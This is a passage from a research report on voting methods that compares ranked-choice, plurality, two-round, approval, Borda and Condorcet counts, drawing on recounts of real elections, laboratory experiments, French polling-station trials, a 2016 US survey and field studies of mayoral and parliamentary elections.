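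| Count | Burlington 2009 | Alaska, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Wright | Peltola |
| Two-round | Kiss | Peltola |
| Ranked-choice | Kiss | Peltola |
| Condorcet | Montroll | Begich |
| Approval, favourite only | Wright | Peltola |
| Approval, first and second of the final three | Montroll | Begich |

Approval voting would have elected Begich if more than about 35% of the voters with a second choice had also approved that candidate, again assuming the same share in every group. Palin's and Peltola's supporters might not have been equally willing to approve a second candidate. If Peltola's supporters expected Begich to be her closest rival, they had a good reason to approve only her, and they would have done so if they followed the leader rule.

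Palin's supporters had the clearest reason for regret. If 2,583 of those who ranked Begich second had ranked him first, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have won. Graham-Squire and McCune calculate that the same would have happened if 5,400 of these voters had stayed home. By voting, they helped elect Peltola, the candidate they liked least, which is a real instance of the no-show paradox.

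Peltola, the winner, could also have lost by gaining first-choice votes. If 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have fallen behind Begich, and Begich would have beaten Peltola in the final round by about 2,400 votes.

The recount is a poor guide to what would have happened in Alaska under plurality voting. Under plurality with party primaries, Republicans would normally have had one nominee, so Palin and Begich would not both have been on the final ballot. These ballots suggest that Begich would have beaten Peltola as the Republican nominee, but that Palin would have lost to her.

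### When the Condorcet winner loses, and who could have helped

McCune and Wilson state that when a three-candidate election has a Condorcet winner, ranked-choice voting fails to elect that candidate only if he or she has the fewest first choices. Otherwise, the Condorcet winner reaches the final round and wins it. Burlington and Alaska both fit this rule. Electing the Condorcet winner in Alaska would therefore have meant electing the candidate with the fewest first choices, and McCune and Wilson doubt that voters would accept many results like that.

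Their data include other misses, such as the 2021 mayoral election in Hunters Hill, Australia, and a 2021 city council election in Moab, Utah. Both look like centre squeezes.

Groups of voters had somewhat more opportunities to vote strategically than these failures suggest. Graham-Squire and McCune searched their 182 elections for a group that could have elected a candidate they liked better than the winner by ranking that candidate first. They found such a group in seven of the elections (3.8%). In a 2016 city council race in Berkeley, California, only 130 voters would have been enough.

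They could also be very hard to organise. In the 2008 race for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, the last three candidates were Bunney with 118,690 votes, McCarthy with 92,208 and Goings with 77,417. After Goings was eliminated, McCarthy beat Bunney. Some of Bunney's supporters preferred Goings to McCarthy and could have elected Goings by ranking him first, but only if between 14,792 and 26,481 of them had switched. Goings would still have finished last if fewer had switched, while a larger number would have eliminated Bunney and left McCarthy to beat Goings. The voters would also have had to know in advance that Bunney would lose to McCarthy.

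Everyone who preferred the other candidate could have joined the plan without making it fail in only three of the seven elections: Burlington, Alaska and Minneapolis Ward 2. Graham-Squire and McCune think Alaska was the only one where voters might have worked out beforehand what to do. It had three candidates, and Palin was a polarising national figure whose supporters could probably have foreseen that she would lose to Peltola. These results agree with the simulations in the previous section.

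No known simple test finds every monotonicity failure or no-show paradox when an election has more than three candidates or incomplete ballots, so the program may have missed some. The reported rates, 1.6% for monotonicity failures and 0.5% for no-show paradoxes, are therefore minimums.

### How often ranked-choice voting elects a weak candidate

A method can miss the Condorcet winner and still elect somebody whom most voters find tolerable, so McCune and Wilson asked how often ranked-choice voting elects the weakest of three candidates. Because ranked-choice voting cannot elect the Condorcet loser or the candidate with the fewest first choices, they used other definitions of "weakest". One is the candidate with the fewest points under the Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Another is the Bucklin loser, who is usually the candidate with the fewest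 first and second places combined when nobody has a majority of first choices. McCune and Wilson treat the Bucklin loser as a stand-in for the candidate who would get the fewest approvals.

They applied these tests to real ballots from three countries. In elections with more than three candidates, they ran the ranked-choice count until three remained. For the Scottish elections in the table, they first kept only one candidate from each party.

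| Ranked-choice winner was | United States (401) | Australia (325) | Scotland (1,128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda loser, ballots as cast | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bucklin loser, ballots as cast | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Borda loser, ballots completed | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Bucklin loser, ballots completed | 9 | 11 | 37 |

In the first row, candidates left off a ballot share the points for the remaining places. The last two rows fill in the missing ranks on ballots that name only one candidate. For instance, if 60% of A's supporters who ranked a second candidate chose B, McCune and Wilson assumed that 60% of those who ranked only A would also prefer B to C. This raises the American total from two Bucklin losers to nine, still only 2.2% of the elections. The ballots don't show whether the increase reflects real preferences that voters left unranked or comes from assigning preferences to people who saw no difference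 between the other two candidates.

The two American cases are Moab and the Minneapolis Ward 2 election, where each of the three leading candidates was the weakest on some measure. In a 2015 state election in Lismore, Australia, the winner came last on one version of the Borda count but was the Condorcet winner, so a weak winner does not always mean that ranked-choice voting missed a better candidate.

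McCune and Wilson also simulated elections in which voters support candidates close to them on one or two political issues. Here they defined the weakest candidate as the one with the greatest total distance from the voters. With two issues and voters clustered at opposite ends of each, ranked-choice voting elected that candidate in 2.7% of elections when all voters ranked every candidate. The rate rose to 21.2% when each voter had a 35% chance of marking only one candidate, which is typical of American three-candidate races. With one issue and two clusters of voters, it rose from 0.7% to 9.8%.

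Condorcet methods were generally a little less likely than ranked-choice voting to elect the candidate farthest from the voters when ballots ranked every candidate. When ballots ranked only some candidates, both methods elected that candidate more often, and at about the same rate. Plurality was much more likely than either to elect that candidate.

### Distance from the median voter

Another way to judge a winner is by distance from the median voter, the person with half the electorate on either side. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz compared winners this way using the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans. For each state, they placed 100,000 simulated voters on a line according to how strongly respondents identified with a party. They then picked four of those voters at random as candidates, had every voter rank the four from nearest to farthest, and repeated this 100,000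 times. In most states, ranked-choice winners were much farther from the median voter than Condorcet winners, and the gap was especially large where voters formed two opposing camps.

The comparison favours Condorcet methods by design. When all voters rank candidates by their distance along one line, the candidate nearest the median voter beats every other candidate head-to-head. No other method can therefore score higher than a Condorcet method on this measure, and the simulation can show only how much worse the others do.

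McCune and colleagues changed several of these assumptions. They argued that a strong Democrat is not necessarily far to the left, and that people who identify with neither party are not necessarily centrists. So they placed voters by how liberal or conservative they called themselves, which in most states produced three clusters instead of two. In a more polarised version, they moved many of the moderate voters towards the party they leaned to. Their simulated voters did not always rank candidates strictly by position on the line, and many ranked only some of them.

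With these changes, ranked-choice and Condorcet winners differed much less in their average distance from the median voter, partly because Condorcet methods elected less moderate candidates than in the earlier study. An example with 38 voters on the left, 20 in the centre and 42 on the right shows how short ballots can cause this. Voters on the left and right rank the centrist second, and centre voters split their second choices equally between the other two candidates. If everyone ranks all three, the centrist wins head to head against the right-wing candidate by 58 to 42 and against the left-wing candidate by 62 to 38. Ranked-choice voting eliminates the centrist and elects the right-wing candidate by 52 to 48.

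Now suppose half of each group ranks only a favourite. The centrist keeps 20 first choices but gets only 19 second choices from the left, and loses to the right-wing candidate by 42 to 39. The right-wing candidate also beats the left-wing one by 47 to 43, and so becomes the Condorcet winner. The two methods now produce the same winner, but it is the less moderate candidate, even though voters' opinions of the candidates may not have changed.

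Recounts of real elections cannot show whether ranked-choice voting really elected the Condorcet winner or only appears to have done so because voters left some candidates unranked. A voter who ranks neither a centrist nor a rival may be indifferent between them, and then it is correct to leave that voter out of their head-to-head count. But if the voter preferred the centrist and simply did not rank either, the recount understates the centrist's support and makes ranked-choice voting look better at electing the Condorcet winner than it is.

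Plurality remained the worst of the five methods that McCune and colleagues tested and tended to elect the most extreme winners. The Borda count and Bucklin voting, which counts first choices and then adds lower ones until a candidate has a majority, sometimes elected candidates closer to the median voter than ranked-choice or Condorcet methods did. McCune and colleagues do not recommend a method on this basis and caution that their simulated states may not match the real electorates, because people's descriptions of their politics in a survey only roughly predict how they would rank four candidates.

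## Experiments in which people vote under several methods

Experiments can show how the same voters fill in different kinds of ballot. Recounts cannot, because they apply several methods to ballots that people cast under only one. In laboratory experiments, researchers pay participants according to who wins. The payments determine participants' preferences, so researchers can tell whether a ballot is sincere. In other experiments, voters mark extra ballots alongside a real election or in a survey. These voters have real opinions about real candidates, but their extra ballots do not affect who wins.

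### Fourteen voters and a divided majority

Weber's example of a majority split between X and Y has a close relative in the laboratory. Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, a team that included Myerson and Weber, paid 168 students at the University of Iowa to vote in groups of 14. Everyone in a group knew what each voter would earn from each result:

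| Voters | Orange wins | Green wins | Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| 6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

Blue is the Condorcet loser, because eight of the 14 voters prefer both Orange and Green to Blue. Under plurality, if everyone votes sincerely, Blue wins with six votes, while Orange and Green get four each. Under approval voting, the eight can defeat Blue by approving both Orange and Green, but they face the same temptation to bullet vote as the two allied camps in the earlier example. With these payments, a supporter of Orange should approve Green too unless an Orange–Green tie is more than 2.25 times as likely as a Green–Blue tie.

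Each group held eight elections in a row under plurality, approval voting or the Borda count. Half the groups also held a poll before every election. The table counts a tie for first place as a fraction of a win.

| | Plurality | Approval | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue wins, no polls | 26% | 19% | 10% |
| Blue wins, with polls | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| Average vote shares of first, second and third, no polls | 52, 38, 10 | 38, 33, 29 | 39, 33, 28 |

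Votes concentrated on two candidates under plurality, as Duverger's law predicts, while the other two methods produced close three-way races. The eight majority voters cast about 37% of their plurality ballots for their second choice. Blue won less often under approval voting than under plurality, but the evidence for a difference is modest. If Blue were equally likely to win under all three methods, a gap this large between plurality and the other two combined would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

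Plurality voters also needed practice. In the sessions with polls, Blue won six plurality elections outright, all in early rounds and five in the first or second. Real voters seldom get eight tries with the same candidates and electorate, so the early rounds may be the better guide to real elections.

Polls helped plurality voters agree on a candidate. In 44 of the 48 plurality polls, either Orange or Green was ahead of the other, and whichever was ahead won or tied for first in 41 of the elections that followed. Orange and Green were tied in the other four polls, and Blue then won three of those elections and tied for first in the fourth.

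Under approval voting, polls tended to change votes in ways that made their predictions wrong. Blue led five approval polls but won none of the five elections outright, because supporters of Orange and Green were more likely to approve both when Blue looked dangerous. The leader rule predicts this response. This response also gave participants a reason to answer polls misleadingly, since Blue did better if the majority thought Blue was weak. Only about half of the poll ballots from Blue's supporters approved Blue alone. Among the majority voters, nearly a quarter of poll ballots made no sense as votes, which Forsythe and colleagues explain as attempts to exaggerate the threat from Blue. Laslier's theory assumes that voters know roughly who is ahead, but participants in a group this small and well informed had a reason to hide it.

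Some of the coordination came from features specific to the laboratory. In two of the plurality groups with polls, Orange and Green took turns winning, which makes sense only if voters expect to vote together again. Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*, found that the winner was usually whichever majority candidate was listed first on the ballot.

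Paid participants may care about more than their own payment. Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and García-Segarra (2025), in *The framing of elections*, described the same kind of vote to some participants as a competition and to others as cooperation. Under plurality, the competitive description made egalitarian options less likely to win, mainly because some voters switched to the option that paid them most. This effect did not appear under approval voting.

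### Five candidates on a line

The Iowa experiment left out two-round and ranked-choice voting. *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues, 2010) covered all four methods with 734 participants in Paris, Lille and Montreal, most of them students. Groups of 21 or about 63 chose among five candidates at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. The participants' own assigned positions were spread evenly along the line. At the end, one election was drawn at random, and each participant received 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus the distance between their position and the winner's.

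Every group voted four times under plurality and four times under the two-round method. Six groups of 21 then voted four times under approval voting, and four other groups of 21 did so under ranked-choice voting. The candidates were A to E, from left to right, and C, in the centre, would beat every rival head-to-head.

| | Plurality | Two-round | Approval | Ranked-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 92 | 92 | 24 | 16 |
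| C won | 45 | 51 | 19 | 0 |
| B or D won | 47 | 41 | 5 | 16 |

C loses under ranked-choice voting because of a centre squeeze. In a group of 21 sincere voters, each candidate starts with between three and five first choices. When A and E are eliminated, their supporters move to B and D, who then have eight or nine votes each, and C is eliminated next. This happened repeatedly across groups because the researchers positioned the candidates to produce it. The result shows that real people's ranked ballots can produce the squeeze, but not how often candidates line up this way. The 16 elections also came from only four groups, each voting repeatedly on the same candidates.

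Van der Straeten and colleagues compared individual votes with the predictions of several models. A sincere voter chooses the nearest candidate. A strategic voter chooses whichever vote earns the most on average, given a nearly correct forecast of the other votes. A voter using a rule of thumb chooses the nearest of the two or three leading candidates. The table shows how often each model predicted the vote correctly in the first and fourth elections of a series.

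| | Sincere | Strategic | Nearest of top two | Nearest of top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, first election | 69% | 54% | 50% | 68% |
| Plurality, fourth election | 45% | 87% | 80% | 67% |
| Two-round, first election | 74% | 54% | 43% | 64% |
| Two-round, fourth election | 55% | 63% | 67% | 76% |

Plurality voters learned to vote strategically within four elections. In two-round elections, votes concentrated on three candidates, B, C and D, rather than two, and the top-three rule fitted best. Each percentage covers only the cases in which a model predicted a single vote. In two-round elections, there were 574 such votes for the strategic model and 2,646 for the sincere model.

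The strategic model failed for voters at position 7, who would earn 19 if B won, 17 if C won and 13 if D won. A second round between B and D would be a toss-up, so they would earn 16 on average. C would win any second round, so they would earn 17 if C got there. They should therefore vote for C in the first round, even though B is closer to them and has a good chance, but few did. When the strategic vote differed from the sincere one in a two-round election, voters in moderate positions voted strategically in only 17 of 91 cases.

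The researchers' strategic model for approval voting, the leader rule, correctly predicted 87% of decisions about whether to approve a candidate. That is less impressive than 87% would be for a plurality vote among five candidates, because always predicting that participants would withhold approval would have been right 63% of the time. But the leader rule did well from the first election, before participants had seen any results, and voters almost never approved a candidate while withholding approval from one they liked more.

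Ranked-choice ballots ranked the candidates in the voter's true order of preference in about 90% of all pairs. Van der Straeten and colleagues concluded that people vote strategically when the calculation is simple, as under plurality and approval voting, use a rule of thumb when it is somewhat harder, and vote sincerely when it is too hard, as under ranked-choice voting.

The plurality and approval results support the first part of that conclusion, but the rest is less certain. Even under plurality, where the calculation is easy, moderate voters with a reason to desert their favourite did so in only 79 of 147 cases, while voters near the ends of the line did so in 392 of 439. People may be more willing to abandon a hopeless candidate than one with a fair chance, however easy the calculation is.

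The researchers did not work out which ranked-choice ballot would have served each voter best. Ranking the candidates sincerely may often have been the best strategy, because once A and E were eliminated, C was usually too far behind B and D for any one voter to prevent C's elimination.

### What people do when the calculation is too hard

Dellis and Kröger (2024), in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting*, tested the claim about difficulty more directly by removing the need to guess how others would vote. Each of their 104 participants, in Quebec City and Montreal, voted alongside three computerised voters whose ballots were already on the screen. The participant earned 40 Canadian dollars if their first choice won, 30 for the second, 20 for the third and 10 for the fourth. Everyone faced six sets of computerised ballots, each twice in a row, under both ranked-choice voting and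 the Borda count. Participants had to answer every question about a method's rules correctly before voting under it.

In one set, the computerised ballots ranked the candidates B, A, C on one ballot and C, A, B on the other two. A participant who truly preferred A to B and B to C could cast a sincere ballot by ranking them in that order. A and B would then have one first choice each and C two. Drawing lots would eliminate A or B, and the survivor would tie with C. A would win a quarter of the time, B a quarter and C half, for an average payment of $27.50. Putting B first instead would produce a tie between B and C, for an average payment of $25. The sincere ballot was therefore the best choice, but only 22% of participants cast it, while 36% ranked B first and A second. Under the Borda count, where the sincere ballot was also best, 55% cast it.

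The table below shows the first attempts across all six sets. Some ballots count in more than one row, because a sincere ballot or a swap is sometimes also the best ballot.

| | Ranked-choice | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Cast a ballot that was best | 35.4% | 49.2% |
| Cast the same ballots where they were not best | 34.4% | 20.4% |
| Cast a sincere ballot | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| Swapped first and second choices only | 38.5% | 28.0% |
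| After casting a best ballot, repeated it | 61.5% | 91.9% |

Under ranked-choice voting, participants cast these ballots almost as often when they were the wrong choice as when they were the right one, so many of the successes look like luck. Nearly four in ten people who had found a best ballot abandoned it on the second attempt. People with stronger numerical skills and people who took longer to decide did better under the Borda count, but not under ranked-choice voting. In this experiment, difficulty kept people from voting strategically with any success.

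It did not make most participants vote sincerely. Three of the six sets had three candidates and three had four, so someone ranking at random would have cast a sincere ballot about 10% of the time. Participants did so 20% of the time. Much more often, they ranked their second choice first. Dellis and Kröger compare this to strategic voting under plurality, where supporters of a trailing candidate switch to a contender. This report calls that compromising, and participants often did it when it cost them money.

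This result is compatible with the 90% in the earlier experiment, because Van der Straeten and colleagues counted pairs of candidates and Dellis and Kröger counted whole ballots. A ranking of five candidates contains ten pairs, so if every voter swapped their first two choices and ranked the rest truthfully, 90% of pairs would be in the right order but no ballot would be sincere.

There are reasons not to expect nearly 40% of voters to do this in a public election. Dellis and Kröger used only sets of ballots in which the participant could change the result, and an honest ranking was the best choice in only three of the six. With four voters, ties and drawn lots were also common. Voters in a city also have no list of everyone else's rankings to prompt them to look for a strategic ballot. But the experiment undermines some campaigners' argument that ranked-choice voting is so complicated that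 people will give up on strategy and rank honestly. It also matters for recounts, which assume that each ballot shows the voter's true order.

### Extra ballots at French polling stations

Researchers have tested approval voting on real electorates in France more often than in most countries, though never in a binding election. On 21 April 2002, during the first round of the presidential election, they set up tables, booths and ballot boxes next to the official ones in the village of Gy-les-Nonains and at five polling stations in Orsay, near Paris. They had written to every registered voter a week earlier. After casting an official vote, people could mark an approval ballot listing the same 16 candidates. *Lessons From In Situ Experiments during French Elections* (Laslier 2009) reports that 2,597 of 3,346 voters took part, including 92% of those in Gy.

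The official first round was a shock. The far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen beat the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin, to second place and met Jacques Chirac in the second round. Jospin had competed with several other candidates of the left, and the approval ballots from Gy show how much their support overlapped:

| Candidate | Approvals | Also approved Jospin |
|---|---|---|
| Noël Mamère, Green | 67 | 40 |
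| Robert Hue, Communist | 37 | 26 |
| Christiane Taubira, Left Radical | 33 | 23 |

The official ballot limited these voters to one name, but Jospin did not reach the top two in Gy even when they could approve several candidates. Chirac received 139 approvals, Le Pen 119, Jospin 87 and the centrist François Bayrou 85. Of the 119 people who approved Le Pen, 51 also approved Chirac. Gy is one small village, so its ballots are weak evidence of what would have happened nationally.

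Researchers repeated the exercise at later presidential elections. *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting* (Baujard and Igersheim, 2010) describes the 2007 experiment, held at six polling stations in Alsace, Normandy and the Pays de la Loire. Participants circled the names they approved and, on the same sheet, gave every candidate a score of 0, 1 or 2. The designers rejected a scale of −1, 0 and 1 because a candidate many voters left blank could then outscore one they knew and disliked.

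Two kinds of bias affect all these trials. People who decline an extra ballot may have different politics from those who accept one, and a handful of towns do not vote like the whole of France. Researchers can correct for this by giving more weight to ballots from under-represented groups, but they have to know which ballots those are. The 2002 ballots were anonymous and carried no other information, so Laslier considers the correction harder than in an ordinary survey. Baujard and Igersheim also asked some participants to fill in a questionnaire.

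*Vote par approbation, vote par note* describes a 2012 trial in three municipalities that corrected for both biases. It reports that approval voting still ranked the candidates differently from the official first round, and that letting voters give scores increased the difference, whichever scale they used. So the changes in order do not seem to come only from who took part.

Ballots on which voters can mark several candidates can also change how researchers interpret an election. The official result of France's 2017 presidential election suggested that voters had rejected the established parties. But Baujard, in *Retelling the Story of the 2017 French Presidential Election*, found from approval ballots that voters seemed less attached to the old barriers between political camps, and between traditional and populist parties, without having turned against the established parties themselves.

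French participants approved about two or three candidates on average, out of a long list:

| Election | Candidates | Average approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 16 | 3.15 |
| 2007 | 12 | 2.23 |
| 2012 | 10 | 2.63 |
| 2017 | 11 | 2.42 |

Bullet voting, or approving only one candidate, could be more common in a binding approval election than in the 2002 experiment, where only 11% of voters did it. Those voters had no reason to bullet vote, because the ballots decided nothing and a second approval could not defeat their favourite. The candidates also had no reason to discourage second approvals, since they were campaigning for an election in which each person had one vote.

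Voters also need to understand how a method works before their ballots can show how they would use it. Laslier thinks one sentence is enough to explain approval voting, but he is less confident about a 2007 trial of ranked-choice voting in northern France, where some participants probably ranked candidates without knowing how the rankings would be counted. Experimenters can demonstrate a count and quiz people on it in a laboratory, but they don't have time to do so at a polling station. Filling in the ballot can be a problem too. Institute H21's *Casting multiple votes is easy for voters but ranking causes issues* reports that, in a test of several ballot types, about 9% of participants failed to produce a valid ranked ballot when they had to rank every candidate. The institute promotes a different method, D21, in which voters mark several names.

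### Clinton, Sanders and the 2016 American survey

The French trials compared approval voting with an official vote. A survey just before the 2016 American presidential election asked each respondent to vote under plurality, approval, ranked-choice and score voting. In score voting, voters give each candidate a score and the highest total wins. Igersheim, Durand and colleagues analysed the survey's 2,347 responses in *Comparing Voting Methods* (2022). The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, designed and commissioned the survey, and one of the paper's four authors worked there.

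About half the respondents chose among the four main nominees, and Hillary Clinton won under every method. The other half had nine candidates, including Bernie Sanders, who had lost the Democratic primaries to Clinton. The three strongest candidates in that group did as follows:

| | Plurality | Approval | Score, out of 5 | Ranked-choice, last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 31.4% | 39.8% | 2.32 | 33% |
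| Sanders | 20.0% | 39.3% | 2.72 | 28% |
| Trump | 27.8% | 33.7% | 2.00 | 39% |

Clinton won the plurality vote. The ranked-choice count eliminated Sanders in third place, and Clinton then beat Trump by 54% to 46%. Sanders won clearly under score voting. Under approval voting, Clinton led Sanders by half a point, which was too little to establish a winner. When the researchers redrew the sample at random thousands of times, Clinton came first about 60% of the time. In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, the researchers wrote that approval and score voting "both identified Bernie Sanders as the winner", but their data support this only for score voting. The article mentioned the approval tie only in brackets.

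Respondents also rated how much they wanted each candidate elected, regardless of the candidate's chances. By these ratings, Sanders would beat Clinton head-to-head with 54%, and would also beat every other candidate, so ranked-choice voting eliminated a Condorcet winner. But on the ranked ballots, 51% put Clinton above Sanders, so by that measure ranked-choice voting elected the Condorcet winner. The difference matters for recounts, which use only the ranked ballots. Both figures are approximate. Respondents could rank only three of the nine candidates, many gave two candidates the same rating, and 51% is within sampling error of an even split.

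Strategic voting was rare in the survey. With nine candidates, 5.2% of respondents gave their plurality vote to someone they had not rated highest, and 4.4% ranked such a candidate first under ranked-choice voting. Of those who rated Sanders above Clinton, only about 4% voted for Clinton under plurality. These rates are far below those in the laboratory, where majority voters in Iowa cast more than a third of their plurality ballots for a second choice, and voters in Canada swapped their top two choices on nearly 40% of ranked ballots. Survey respondents had nothing to gain from voting strategically, and they gave their honest ratings in the same questionnaire, which may have encouraged them to vote consistently with those ratings.

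Sincerity was less common lower down the ranked ballots. A quarter of respondents did not list their three favourites in the order of their ratings. Igersheim and colleagues could explain only about 4% of all ballots as simple attempts to help or hurt Clinton or Trump. On another 2%, respondents ranked whichever of the two they disliked among their top three, perhaps because they thought that leaving the candidate off would hide their opposition. More than half of the discrepancies involved minor candidates, about whom many respondents probably had no settled opinion.

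Americans were much more likely than French voters to approve only one candidate. About half of the Americans did so when there were nine candidates, and nearly three-quarters did when there were four. Igersheim and colleagues suggest that Americans have less practice in weighing several serious candidates, and many respondents did not know the minor ones. A simulation that assumes voters approve the same number of candidates in every electorate will be wrong in at least one of these countries.

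The survey shows that changing the ballot was enough to change who came first, even when people answered at the same moment and with the same opinions. It does not show that Sanders would have won the presidency under score voting. Respondents were comparing two candidates at the end of a general election campaign with Sanders, who had not faced one against Trump. The survey also counted votes nationally, whereas the Electoral College adds them up by state.

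### Adding real consequences

Artiga Gonzalez, Granic and colleagues, in *Incentivized choice in large-scale voting experiments*, tried to give voters a stake in the result without paying them individually. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,240 Dutch people and donated money to the campaign funds of whichever party won. They report that their results support earlier findings, which offers some reassurance about surveys with hypothetical votes. However, most people care much less about a donation than about who governs them, and one vote among hundreds has little effect on where the money goes.

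In *Vote to Give*, Liu (2024) used contests between charities as a stand-in for elections. People who voted in ranked-choice contests were up to 11 percentage points more likely to take part in later ones, though the increase varied between contests. Laboratory sessions and single surveys cannot measure this kind of effect, because their participants are already present and vote at the researchers' request. In politics, however, much of the pressure to desert a favourite comes from fear of who might win instead. Charity contests create less of that fear, since a voter who wants to fund a food bank rarely dreads a win for an animal shelter.

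## Field evidence comparing plurality with two-round elections

Public elections have the stakes that experiments lack, but places that use different voting methods usually differ in other ways. A country that elects its president over two rounds may have many parties because of its history rather than its voting method. Brazil and Italy allow a cleaner comparison because both elect mayors by plurality in municipalities below a certain size and by two-round voting in larger ones. Municipalities just below the cut-off should otherwise resemble those just above it. Researchers look for a sudden jump in results at the cut-off, after allowing for gradual trends with size. They call this a regression discontinuity design.

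### Brazilian cities around 200,000 voters

Brazilian cities with more than 200,000 registered voters hold a second round for mayor if nobody wins a majority of valid votes. Smaller cities use plurality. Fujiwara (2011), in *A Regression Discontinuity Test of Strategic Voting and Duverger's Law*, found that plurality leads voters to desert third-placed candidates for the top two. Leal (2017), in *Eleições em dois turnos, competição política e gasto público*, summarises his estimates, which cover the elections of 1996, 2000, 2004 and 2008:

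| Share of the vote at the cut-off | Plurality | Two-round |
|---|---|---|
| Third place and lower | 15% | 23% |
| Fourth place and lower | 4% | 8% |

By subtraction, the third-placed candidate alone gets about 11% under plurality and 15% in the first round of a two-round election. If voters on both sides of the cut-off have the same preferences, roughly a third of those who would support a trailing candidate in a two-round election vote for one of the top two under plurality, while the rest still vote for a trailing candidate. This is closer to the partial desertion in Myatt's model than to the pure two-candidate race in stricter versions of Duverger's law.

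The gap could also arise if more candidates stand where there is a second round. Fujiwara concluded that differences in the candidates' number, parties and observable characteristics could not explain it. The effect was also stronger in close elections, where voters have most reason to be strategic. But few Brazilian cities are near the cut-off, so his estimates of the number of candidates were imprecise. The estimates were slightly higher under two-round voting, and he acknowledged that he could not completely rule out strategic entry or exit by candidates.

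Leal added the 2012 elections and found a smaller gap of 5 percentage points in the vote share of candidates who finished third or lower. Brazil's electoral courts keep the voter rolls, so a mayor would find it hard to move a city across the voter threshold that separates the two systems.

### Italian towns around 15,000 inhabitants

Italians have elected their mayors directly since 1993, by plurality in towns below 15,000 inhabitants and over two rounds in larger ones. *Moderating Political Extremism* (Bordignon, Nannicini and Tabellini, 2016) covers 2,027 mayoral terms in 661 towns with 10,000 to 20,000 inhabitants. At the 15,000 cut-off, two-round voting adds about one candidate for mayor, an increase of 29%. The number of party lists did not jump at that cut-off before 1993, so the electoral rule is the likely cause.

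Bordignon and colleagues then repeated Fujiwara's test separately on races with three candidates and races with more than three. In both groups, plurality voters concentrated their votes on the top two candidates no more than two-round voters did.

Italian parties may coordinate before the election much as Brazilian voters do at the polls. Under plurality, a moderate party that runs separately from a more extreme party on its side risks losing to a united opposition, so the more extreme party can demand a place in the alliance and some influence over its programme. With two rounds, a large moderate party can run alone, qualify for the second round, and then collect many of the more extreme party's voters. In the few towns where Bordignon and colleagues could identify the parties, two-round voting made the Communists less likely to join the main centre-left alliance.

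If so, the candidate plurality voters might have deserted often isn't on the ballot. Bordignon and colleagues accept that this complicates their test. Plurality towns that still have three or more candidates are a selected group, perhaps the ones where parties expected voters to stay loyal.

The rule also seems to affect what mayors do. Left-wing administrations tend to set higher business property taxes, so tax rates change when power passes between left and right. Just above the cut-off, the rate varied about 61% less over time within a town and 71% less between towns of similar size, although mayors lost office about as often as those just below it. Bordignon and colleagues attribute this to weaker extremist influence. Their explanation depends on moderate parties being larger than extreme ones, as they were in Italy. They warn that two-round voting could otherwise strengthen extremists.

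Italian turnout also provides some support for Bouton's assumption that the electorate changes between rounds. Turnout fell in the second round by about 15% of eligible voters, whether the eliminated candidates had won many votes or few.

### Third candidates in French second rounds

In French parliamentary and departmental elections, the second round can have more than two candidates. The top two qualify, as does anyone else whose first-round votes amount to at least 12.5% of registered voters. Whoever gets the most votes in the second round wins, so a second round with three candidates is a plurality election. Its voters are unusually well informed about each candidate's support because they have just seen the first-round results.

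*Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2018) compares races where the third candidate narrowly qualified with races where that candidate narrowly missed. Their 2017 draft covers 7,257 races from eight parliamentary elections between 1978 and 2012 and the local elections of 2011 and 2015. Candidates could hardly aim for the threshold, because reaching it depended on turnout as well as on their own votes. Races on either side of the threshold had similar first-round turnout, numbers of candidates and margins between the top two.

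Only about 55% of the third candidates who narrowly qualified stayed in the race, so Pons and Tricaud scaled up the differences at the threshold to estimate the effect of a candidate who stays. They estimate that such a candidate raises turnout by 3.6 percentage points, reduces blank and spoiled ballots by 3.6 points, and lowers the top two candidates' combined vote by 6.0 points, all measured as shares of registered voters.

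The third candidate thus receives about 13 votes per 100 registered voters. Seven of these come from a net rise in valid votes and six from a net loss by the top two. Pons and Tricaud call the third candidate's voters "loyal" if they would otherwise have chosen nobody, and "switchers" if they would otherwise have backed one of the top two. They estimate that switchers make up 45% to 73% of the third candidate's support. The higher figure applies if the three-way contest also brings in new voters for the top two, whose votes would offset some of those lost to switching.

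An invented constituency with 100 registered voters shows how switchers can change the winner. R is on the right, L on the left and F further right than R:

| | R | L | F | No valid vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F absent | 29 | 26 | – | 45 | R |
| F present | 23 | 26 | 13 | 38 | L |

The six switchers prefer R to L, but they elect L by voting for F. In the real races, too, the third candidate mainly took votes from whichever of the top two was closer politically. Pons and Tricaud looked at elections where the third candidate was to the left or right of both rivals and had little chance of finishing in the top two. In 19.2% of them, the third candidate's presence caused the switchers' second choice, who was also the Condorcet winner, to lose to the candidate they liked least.

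That 19.2% does not apply to all French elections, because no third candidate qualifies in most constituencies and Pons and Tricaud restricted the sample to races where they could identify the switchers' second choice. The candidates near the threshold also had substantial support, since 12.5% of registered voters is about 22% of valid votes at average turnout. Supporters of a candidate with 3% of the vote might be readier to switch.

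Within those limits, the result is hard to reconcile with a theory in which voters care only about who wins. The switchers were willing to vote for their second choice when their favourite was absent, but they stayed with their favourite when that candidate was present and almost certain to lose, even though they had the information they needed to desert. Pons and Tricaud conclude that many of them value expressing a preference. A single vote almost never decides an election, so each switcher gives up very little by voting this way, but together they can make their second choice lose a winnable seat.

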